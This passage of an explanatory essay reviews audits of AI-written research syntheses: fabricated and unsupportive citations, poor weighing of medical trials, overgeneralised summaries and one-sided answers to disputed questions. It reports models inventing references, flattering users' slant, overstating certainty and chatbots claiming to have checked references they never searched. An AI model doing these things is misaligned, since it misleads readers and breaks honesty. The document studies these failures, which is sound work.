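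Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Tuquero that models often make up a reference when they find no exact match, especially if the prompt asks for support for a specific point. People on one side of a dispute are likely to write prompts like that.

Search tools reduce the problem because the model can copy titles and addresses from the pages it has retrieved. In the Spanish plume test, every paper the tools named was real. But the model still has to write the sentence and choose a source for it. It may take a number from one page and a conclusion from another, then cite a third that discusses the same treatment. With retrieval, the cited page probably exists and is on topic, but it may not contain the claim. NotebookLM had access to all the papers when it attributed a referee's sentence to the authors.

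### Why the audits give such different numbers

The most direct way to count invented references is to test the ones AI systems produce. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested more than 200,000 links in April 2026. A program tried to open each link and, if the page didn't load, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Rao and colleagues classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

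Depending on the AI model, 3% to 13% of the links it listed had probably never existed. That range covers only ten models, all now old, which listed about 23,300 links in total. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave another 168,021 links when answering questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of these, 8.2% didn't open, including links to pages that once existed.

Deep research tools varied in how often they invented links. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version produced 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's invented 3.5%, and a further 6.6% were stale. Rao and colleagues couldn't inspect the products, but they suspect that some systems combine the addresses of several retrieved pages into a new one, while others may cite only pages they have visited.

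Rao and colleagues describe their rates as conservative, but the rates could be too high or too low. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented. A model can also give a false address for a real study, so an invented link doesn't always mean that the study is invented.

Other audits look at published papers, where the authors, referees and editors have all had a chance to remove bad references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the largest biomedical audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), they scanned 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper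 in 2,828 cited a nonexistent publication in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold; the twelvefold rise in the headlines refers to the number of invented references per paper.

Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. They counted one as invented if the identifier didn't match the citation and the title was missing from four large databases. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the method's precision as 91%. According to Practical Neurology, the validation did not estimate recall, so nobody knows how many invented references the method missed. The audit also could not establish the cause in each case. Some of the references may have come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated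 papers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of invented references without identifying individual ones. They took 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a sample of PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues used, and measured the share of titles they couldn't match to any known publication. Some titles had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, and that share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase since then to AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. Their estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

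For their *Nature* article, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They found at least one reference to an apparently non-existent work in 65, found none in 22, and couldn't decide about 13. If the rate in the full sample, 65 in more than 4,000, held for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. This extrapolation is rough because the sample came from five large publishers in equal numbers.

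| Audit | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Links in AI answers | Dead links with no archived copy | 3% to 13% of links |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | Wrong identifier, and a title in no database | 1 in 277 papers, early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Preprints and biomedical papers | Unmatched titles above the earlier level | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
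| Naddaf and Quill | Publications from five publishers | Works that reporters couldn't find | About 1 in 60 publications, 2025 |

Part of the difference comes from whether references or papers are counted. Papers often have 40 or 50 references, so a small percentage of references can affect a much larger percentage of papers. The definitions matter too. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in three years.

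*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two designs and suggests why their results differ. Topaz and colleagues left out references without identifiers, about 28 million of 126 million, and an invented reference is probably less likely than a real one to have an identifier. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may include real works that became harder to match for other reasons, such as researchers citing more sources that the databases don't cover. I would treat the Topaz count as a minimum and the Zhao figure as a plausible but less certain estimate of the total.

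Smaller audits found the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with an invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

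### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

The links in an AI synthesis usually lead to real pages about the right subject, but those pages may not support the text. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested whether they do in *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026). Using 130 research questions, they had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its source and downloaded the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

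| Model | Link works | On the topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always worked, yet its sources supported fewer than half of the claims. All these models have successors, which may do better.

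Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two of the models could do. With at most two tool calls (single actions such as a search), the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims. The share fell to 46% with up to 10 calls and to 17% with up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. The average drop is 42 percentage points, which the paper gives as "42%". The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic as the models searched more.

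They suggest that the models mix up which source said what as the material grows. That fits the pattern, but the models may also be answering different questions. With two searches a model can report only a few simple facts, while with 150 it may make more specific claims that are harder to support.

The scoring was strict and may exaggerate the failures. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that were the model's own comments. The judge also failed claims it was uncertain about, not only those the page contradicted. The topic check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support check did too, it would have missed evidence further down long articles. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the gap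 between relevance and support, which appeared in all 14 models. DeepTRACE, an audit of AI search tools, also scores citations for support.

### How many citations to check

If a share p of the citations in a long list is bad, the chance that a random check of n citations finds no bad ones is (1 − p)^n. If 5% are bad and a reader checks 20, that chance is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If all 20 are good, the reader can be 95% confident only that no more than about 14% of the list is bad.

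| Share of citations that are bad | Chance that 20 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 23% | 0.5% | 12 |
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |

The odds of catching a bad reference are slightly better in a short list. If three of 60 references are bad, a reader who checks 20 at random will miss all three 29% of the time.

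The last two rows are close to the rates of unsupported claims that Onweller and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. A reader who compares a dozen sentences with their sources will probably detect a problem of that size. Invented references are usually rarer. Zhao and colleagues also found them spread across many papers, with one or two among many good references, so few papers contain enough of them to make the problem obvious. It makes sense to check the whole list for invented references with software, and to use the available reading time to check whether the sources support the text.

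Checking a random sample of citations gives an estimate of how reliable they are overall, but the verdict on a dispute may depend on only a few of them. If the argument that one side is right depends on eight citations, the reader should check all eight, then a random sample of the rest.

### What automated checkers get wrong

Most reference checkers extract the title, authors and identifiers from each entry and search for them in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex. They sometimes miss bad references and flag good ones. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set for measuring both errors. One part contains 2,500 fakes made by altering real references, for example by replacing a keyword in the title or inventing an author. The other contains 467 bad references and 2,889 good ones from real manuscripts. *CiteAudit* counts a reference as fake if any main field is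 wrong, including the author or the venue, a much broader definition than in the Topaz or Zhao audits.

On the artificial set, GPT-5.2 missed 9% of the fakes and flagged none of the good references. On the real manuscripts, it missed 22% of the fakes and flagged 48% of the good references. GPTZero, a commercial checker, missed 28% and flagged 47%. Shi and colleagues' own system, which searches the web and then Google Scholar if necessary, missed 5% and flagged 5%. They also found that general chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, so a chatbot's statement that it has verified a reference is weak evidence without a record of the search.

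Even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong when invented references are rare. If ten of 1,000 references were invented, the CiteAudit system would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 51 of the 990 real ones, so only about one flag in six would be right.

Badalova and Mayr compared five free checkers in July 2026 on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker missed only one of the 33 but flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 good references but missed 15 bad ones. The references came from three documents, which are too few to rank the tools. Common causes of error included badly extracted PDF text and gaps in the databases, which could make a real paper in a regional journal look invented. Someone should therefore check each flagged reference by hand. *Nature*'s reporters tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, and finally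 searched the cited journal's archive.

AI systems can also check their own links before they answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which opens a link and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. However, the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links in the final answers, often because of paywalls or robot filters. It also doesn't check whether a page supports the sentence that cites it, so a model could pass the check by replacing a dead link with a working one to a page that supports the sentence less well.

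### When invented references enter the literature

Many physicists and computer scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review. Invented references have become common enough that the site now threatens a one-year ban for authors who leave them, or other unchecked AI output, in a manuscript, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Zhao and colleagues, whose data end in August 2025, estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of non-existent references found in accepted ones, but moderators do not systematically check reference lists.

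Journals caught few of the remaining invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

This is a problem for any later synthesis because databases can pick up the invented work from the papers that cite it. Google Scholar lists some publications that exist only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their own procedure accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so it would accept an invented work that several papers had cited.

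The Decoder reports that review articles had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers in the Topaz audit, and AI systems that summarise a field are likely to use reviews as sources. Some invented references have already reached systematic reviews, according to Columbia Nursing. A meta-analysis has more protection than a synthesis that weighs studies in words, because a reviewer can't extract an effect and a standard error from a paper that doesn't exist.

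Suppose a review states that a treatment prevents relapse and cites an invented trial. An AI synthesis then repeats the claim and cites the review. That citation passes the first four checks because the review exists, the link works, the subject is right and the review makes the same claim. If three other reviews have copied the reference to the trial, the synthesis may describe the finding as well established. To catch the error, the reader has to trace the claim back through the reviews and check whether it leads to a paper that reports its own data.

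## Weak and conflicting medical trials

Even when every reference is real and supports its sentence, a synthesis's conclusions still depend on how much weight each study gets. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) isolated this weighting in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They gave 24 language models the same studies that Cochrane reviewers had used, so no searching or screening was needed, and asked questions that the reviewers had already answered.

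The resulting test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions drawn from 100 reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Three annotators wrote the questions from the results in the reviews' abstracts. They kept a question only if the text available to the models included usable numbers for studies that together carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

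### Five possible answers

| Answer | When the annotators used it |
|---|---|
| Higher, or lower | The reviewers reported a difference, even a hedged one ("may reduce") |
| No difference | The reviewers reported no difference, or no significant difference |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers had results but found them too uncertain to draw a conclusion |
| Insufficient data | No study gave the reviewers enough data on that outcome to analyse |

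One question is whether schoolchildren and staff who had been near someone with COVID-19 have a higher, lower or equal rate of positive PCR tests if they test daily and keep attending, compared with isolating for ten days. The reviewers had one trial, which found 0.96 times as many symptomatic infections with daily testing (95% interval 0.75 to 1.22).

DeepSeek V3, the best of the 24 models tested, answered "no difference". The reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect", which none of the models gave. The reviewers objected that many staff test results were missing and that the interval around the estimate was wide, ranging from a fall in infections of a quarter to a rise of a fifth. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but mentioned neither problem. It also relied on the figure for symptomatic infections, although the question covered all positive tests.

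"No difference" would mean that daily testing is about as safe as isolation, which requires a narrow interval around 1. "Uncertain effect" means that the trial can't establish whether it is. "Insufficient data" would have been the answer if the trial had never counted infections. Models also had difficulty with that category. One question was whether computerised brain training improves quality of life. The three studies supplied had measured thinking and walking but not quality of life, and only three of the 24 models identified the omission.

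### How often the models matched the reviewers

DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%, each with a margin of error of about six points. A program that always answered "no difference" would have scored about 33%. Every model got the same 53 questions wrong. Reasoning models did not consistently beat ordinary ones, and extra training on medical text mostly made models worse. Increasing model size beyond 70 billion parameters helped little.

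The models were most accurate when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and least accurate when it was "uncertain effect". They seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often answered "no difference" instead. Their accuracy also rose with the certainty grade the reviewers gave the evidence. DeepSeek V3 got 92% of the questions right when every source agreed with the review's answer, but 41% when none did.

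Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak findings. They tested whether better instructions would help with a second prompt, which told the models to first summarise each study's design and participants and grade its level of evidence. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. The prompt's grading table may be part of the reason, because it mostly ranks types of study, with randomised trials near the top, and gives little guidance on how to tell a sound trial from a poor one.

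### Counting studies and weighing them

Counting how many trials found a benefit is the easiest way to summarise conflicting trials, but it can give the wrong answer even when every trial is sound. Suppose three trials each find an effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.12. Each 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.44, so none of the three results is significant and the count is zero. Pooling the trials gives the same effect of 0.20, but the interval narrows to 0.06 to 0.34, which excludes zero.

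One MedEvidence question with this structure is whether antibiotics before breast surgery prevent wound infections. It comes with seven studies, of which DeepSeek V3 listed two that found a significant reduction and three that did not. The review found fewer infections with antibiotics, but only two of the 24 models agreed. DeepSeek V3 was one of them, though it did not try to pool the results, and Polzak and colleagues suspect it may have been lucky.

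Counting also fails when a single trial's report is misleading. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, patients on the drug improved significantly from where they started, while those on placebo improved by a smaller, non-significant amount. The trial report presented this as a benefit. The reviewers compared the two groups directly, which is the correct test, and found no difference. All 24 models got this question wrong, and DeepSeek V3 repeated the report's claim.

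These transcripts are better evidence of poor weighing than the gap between 92% and 41%, which is partly circular. To decide whether a source agreed with the review, Polzak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that source alone. When a question had only one source, the model was answering the same question twice, and a wrong answer would usually put the question in the "no agreement" group. The 41% is mildly encouraging, because it means DeepSeek V3 reached the reviewers' answer on some questions in that group although no single study had led it there. It was probably combining studies to some extent.

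The link with certainty grades doesn't have this flaw, because the reviewers assigned the grades. But "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" are most often the right answers when the evidence is weak, so the models' poor performance on weak evidence and their tendency to avoid answering "uncertain" may largely be the same finding.

### Problems with the answer key

The answer key records how one review team worded its conclusion. Some teams write "no significant difference" about a wide confidence interval that others would call uncertain, and the annotators labeled that wording "no difference". The models most often made mistakes on this distinction between no difference and uncertainty.

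In one case the model's answer is easy to defend. The question was whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents more strokes than drugs do. Three trials found no significant benefit in their main analyses, with p-values of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08, though the third found one among patients who received the treatment as planned. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", while the correct answer in the key was "no difference". Reviewers are right to prefer the main analysis, but a p-value of 0.08 is poor evidence that two treatments work equally well.

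The models also had less to read than the reviewers. For 215 of the 329 articles, they had only the abstract, which rarely mentions missing data or who knew which treatment a patient got. DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 points higher when given full texts where available than when given only abstracts. The scoring was also strict, and one correct answer from DeepSeek V3 was marked wrong because it was in bold type. None of this explains the models' failure on the school question, where they had the full article. But 62% probably understates how often the best model's answer was reasonable.

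### Newer models

All 24 models date from spring 2025 or earlier. The closest test of more recent models is harder because they must find the studies themselves. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) turns Cochrane reviews into questions and has models search the web and write a one-paragraph conclusion. A filter hides the Cochrane reviews from them. Another model splits each paragraph into single facts and compares them with the published review. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the review supports, less a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the review's concluding facts that the model included. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

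| Model | Round | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | First, 268 reviews | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| o3-deep-research | First, 268 reviews | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026, 185 reviews | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026, 185 reviews | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026, 185 reviews | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
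| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026, 185 reviews | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly ahead, although the two rounds used different sets of reviews. An F1 of 0.41 isn't comparable to 62% on MedEvidence, and it sounds worse than it is because a true detail that the review doesn't mention lowers precision just as a false one does. In the first round, GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per answer, while the reviewers' conclusions contained about 11.

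Contradictions are more worrying. Only 4.5% of the facts in GPT-5.1's answers contradicted the review, but the answers were so long that 81% contained at least one contradiction. Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 runs and found errors in the synthesis in 18 and in the search or choice of sources in six. Typical mistakes were overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence and giving effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources. The prompt included an instruction to state explicitly when evidence was limited, low in quality or inconsistent.

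*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found a similar pattern when it asked GPT-5 to classify the quality of the evidence behind systematic reviews. GPT-5 was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. It did well when the answer was affirmative but badly when it was "no evidence". Newer models are improving, but the weakness that MedEvidence found in 2025 was still there in 2026.

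### Trials of a bowling ball

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accept what a trial report says. The study took the 203 MedEvidence questions with a definite answer and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. The models were allowed to answer "uncertain".

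The models often gave no definite answer without the studies, but when given the studies they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the real drug. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. With that prompt, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments. One model, given a trial of a SIM card, answered that the term might refer to a flat, absorbable material.

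Mo and colleagues acknowledge that users normally want a model to stick to the documents it receives, and that some of these answers may simply reflect this. But this is a problem in a synthesis, because a fabricated trial will usually look far more plausible than a trial of mustard gas, and a model that accepts the mustard gas trial is unlikely to reject the fabricated one.

### Summaries that go beyond the study

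A synthesis can also overstate the evidence one study at a time. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- A finding about particular patients becomes a claim about a whole category.
- The past tense becomes the present, so that "did not result in" turns into "does not increase".
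- A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with placebo, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

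Such details often explain why trials disagree. When a summary omits them, the trials seem to contradict each other, or readers take the one with the more striking result as representative of the whole field.

The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that contain at least one such broad claim. The newer models, tested in March 2025, summarised each abstract in response to a plain request and, in some cases, also in response to one that told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

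| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts, and they recommend those models for summarizing. That is fair for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made broad claims about as often as ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly.

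Experts who summarise for other experts seem to be more careful. In summaries of 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high for those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together as for the human-written ones in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

Some of these changes, such as replacing "was associated" with "is associated", would mislead few readers, and the study did not test whether the broader claims were true. But most of the changes are towards more confidence, as was NotebookLM's claim of "absolute consensus" about the Spanish plume.

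### Judging the risk of bias

Cochrane's current tool for appraising trials, RoB 2, covers five areas of possible bias: how the trial assigned patients, whether they received the planned treatment, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. For each area the reviewer answers factual questions, and a decision rule turns the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

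Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, had OpenAI's o3-mini-high apply the risk-of-bias tool twice to 29 trials. They ran the test in early 2025 and published the results in September 2026. With "some concerns" and "high risk" counted as one category, the model agreed with Cochrane on 73.1% of judgments in the first run and 75.9% in the second.

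As with screening, accuracy is a poor measure of the model's performance here. Cochrane had found a problem in only 31 of the 145 judgments, so a program that rated everything "low risk" would have agreed 78.6% of the time. The model caught 19 of the 31 problems in its first run, while raising 27 false alarms, and caught 17 in its second. In 55 of the 74 disagreements that Lai and colleagues examined, the model had extracted the same facts as the reviewers but drawn a different conclusion from them.

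Human reviewers also disagree about bias. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study in which experienced reviewers using RoB 2 reached a kappa of 0.16 on the overall rating. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's assessments of 40 trials with those of Cochrane and a newly trained human panel. The model's ratings for individual areas of bias matched Cochrane's 65.2% of the time and the panel's 74.2% of the time. The panel matched Cochrane about 82% of the time, so the model fell about 17 percentage points short of the panel, compared with 35 points short of perfect agreement. The model took 1.9 minutes per trial,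 and a person took 31.5.

More recent results are better, at least for narrow tasks. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, three models agreed with human reviewers on 93% to 98% of ratings in the two easiest areas when choosing between only two levels, but on far fewer when they had to give the exact level. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) could not distinguish GPT-5 models from experts on structured questions about single papers on microbes and cancer. It still lists criticizing methods and detecting contradictions as areas that need work.

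The pattern suggests having the model extract the facts and a person apply the rule, and Huang and colleagues found some support for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own verdicts on whether patients had kept to their treatment matched the panel's for 55% of trials. When the researchers took its answers to the factual questions and applied RoB 2's decision rule themselves, the match rose to 95%. A reader can do the same for the few trials that decide a dispute by asking the model for the facts about each one, with the passage it took them from, and applying the rule by hand.

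## One-sided answers to disputed questions

The same AI system can reach different verdicts depending on how the user words the question. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it adapts its answers to please the user even when that makes the answers wrong. A common explanation, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), is that training rewards answers people approve of. Some researchers also use the term for search systems that favour sources matching the slant of the query. A synthesis involves both searching and writing, so a user who leans towards one side may get studies and a summary that both favour that side.

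### How DeepTRACE scores an answer

*DeepTRACE*, a paper by Venkit, Laban and colleagues from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, measured how often public AI search products give one-sided answers to disputed questions. The study used 303 questions to test products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Perplexity and You.com, and the results describe those products as of 27 August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on contentious issues. Many were slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

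A program collected each answer and its sources from the product's website. A language model split the answer into statements and marked the ones that addressed the question. For debate questions, it also labelled each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral, and rated the confidence of the whole answer from 1 to 5. An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement that agrees and one that disagrees. A one-sided answer with a confidence rating of 5 counts as overconfident.

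To score the citations, the researchers built two tables for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One table records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources the language model judged to support it, based on each page's text. Comparing the two shows when a statement has support somewhere in the list but cites the wrong source. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 57%. One of the six relevant statements has no support in any listed source, so 17% are unsupported.

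| Product | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 52% | 19% | 31% | 68% |
| Bing Chat | 49% | 30% | 23% | 66% |
| Perplexity search | 83% | 82% | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 90% | 71% | 47% | 40% |
| GPT-5 search | 70% | 16% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 55% | 15% | 13% | 79% |
| You.com deep research | 63% | 20% | 75% | 72% |
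| You.com ARI | 0% | not given | 63% | 39% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63% | 6% | 98% | 58% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 0% | 90% | 62% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80% | 11% | 54% | 50% |

According to the paper's summary, citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%, but GPT-5 search and You.com's ARI mode fall below that range. Gemini's figure is 50% in the results table but 40% in the text.

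Deep research modes sounded much less certain than ordinary search but were not consistently more balanced, so cautious wording is not a reliable sign of balance. At Perplexity, the share of overconfident answers fell from 82% in search to 6% in deep research, while the share of one-sided answers fell from 83% to 63%. At You.com, the share of one-sided answers was higher in the standard deep research mode than in search, and at Microsoft it nearly doubled. Copilot Think Deeper gave only one side in 95% of its answers to debate questions, though none of these one-sided answers received the highest confidence rating.

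The paper reports human checks of only part of its automated judging. Human ratings of confidence on 100 answers correlated with the model's at 0.72, and human judgments on 100 support checks correlated at 0.62, which the paper calls moderate. It reports no such check for the sorting of statements into agreeing and disagreeing, although every one-sidedness score depends on that sorting. It also names GPT-5 as the default judge but elsewhere names GPT-4 as the model compared with people.

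Some of the source scores also look doubtful. GPT-5 Deep Research scored exactly 87.5% on three measures that the researchers calculated in different ways, which suggests a copying error. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the 58% citation accuracy is hard to reconcile with the finding that 98% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The broad finding that one-sided answers were common is more reliable than the ranking of products.

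The definition of one-sidedness can also be too lenient or too strict. GPT-5 Deep Research wrote about 142 statements per answer, and an answer would have passed with a single dissenting one. But a question that starts with "why" is often a request for one side's reasons. GPT-5 Deep Research mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and mostly against a ban when asked why we should not. Venkit and colleagues call this sycophantic, but the tool was also doing what the user requested. They did not assess whether any answer was right.

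### The climate paper with a chatbot as lead author

In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published a review with a chatbot, Grok 3 beta from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author and four human co-authors. The review, *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025), concludes that natural processes, not human carbon dioxide emissions, dominate changes in the climate. This contradicts decades of evidence reviewed by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The paper spread quickly on social media, where people promoted it as the first peer-reviewed climate research led by an AI.

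According to the paper's section on author contributions, Grok wrote the whole manuscript and the human authors steered it. They told Grok that it had left out recent papers by Hermann Harde and Willie Soon, and Grok revised its assessment after reviewing the evidence they presented. They also corrected many errors in its references. Soon, an astrophysicist, is a co-author of the paper. Harde, a physicist, is the journal's editor-in-chief, according to Jacob's fact check for the news agency AFP, *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial*.

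Soon or Harde wrote or co-wrote ten of the 47 references. The last paragraph of the conclusion bases its verdict on nine references. Soon or Harde wrote or co-wrote six of these, and the hydrologist Demetris Koutsoyiannis wrote or co-wrote the other three. The list also includes work from the other side, such as a 2019 evaluation of past climate projections by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues. The introduction cites it as an example of claims that models predict well, but the section arguing that models fail doesn't discuss it.

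Adding papers that a system has missed is a normal part of reviewing, and an audit of exclusions has the same purpose. But the additions that the paper describes came from one side, and one of the people choosing them had his own work at stake. Nobody published the conversation, so readers can't see what Grok concluded before the authors intervened or whether anyone asked it for criticisms of the added papers.

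The paper's own figures raise problems for its argument. It states that oceans and land neutralise human emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year by taking up about 5 and 3 billion tonnes, but this leaves 2 billion in the air. It also cites the 2020 lockdowns as evidence against human influence, because carbon dioxide kept rising while emissions fell by 7%. By the paper's own conversion, that fall of 0.7 billion tonnes could have lowered the concentration by at most 0.33 parts per million, in a year when it rose by 2.0. The paper estimates that the natural release during the 1998 El Niño was seven times as large as this fall, so the effect of the lockdowns would be hard to see.

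Climate scientists objected mainly to the evidence. Gavin Schmidt of NASA told Jacob that the work by Soon and colleagues depends on one outlying reconstruction of the sun's past brightness, which a later investigation had found to be "completely made up". The science historian Naomi Oreskes called the use of AI a ploy to make an old, false argument look new. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates scientific malpractice, pointed out that the authors had released datasets but no prompts. The environmental scientist Mark Neff argued that language models can't reason. That objection has become less convincing, and it misses the main problem, which is that even a much better model could reach a bad conclusion from a one-sided set of papers.

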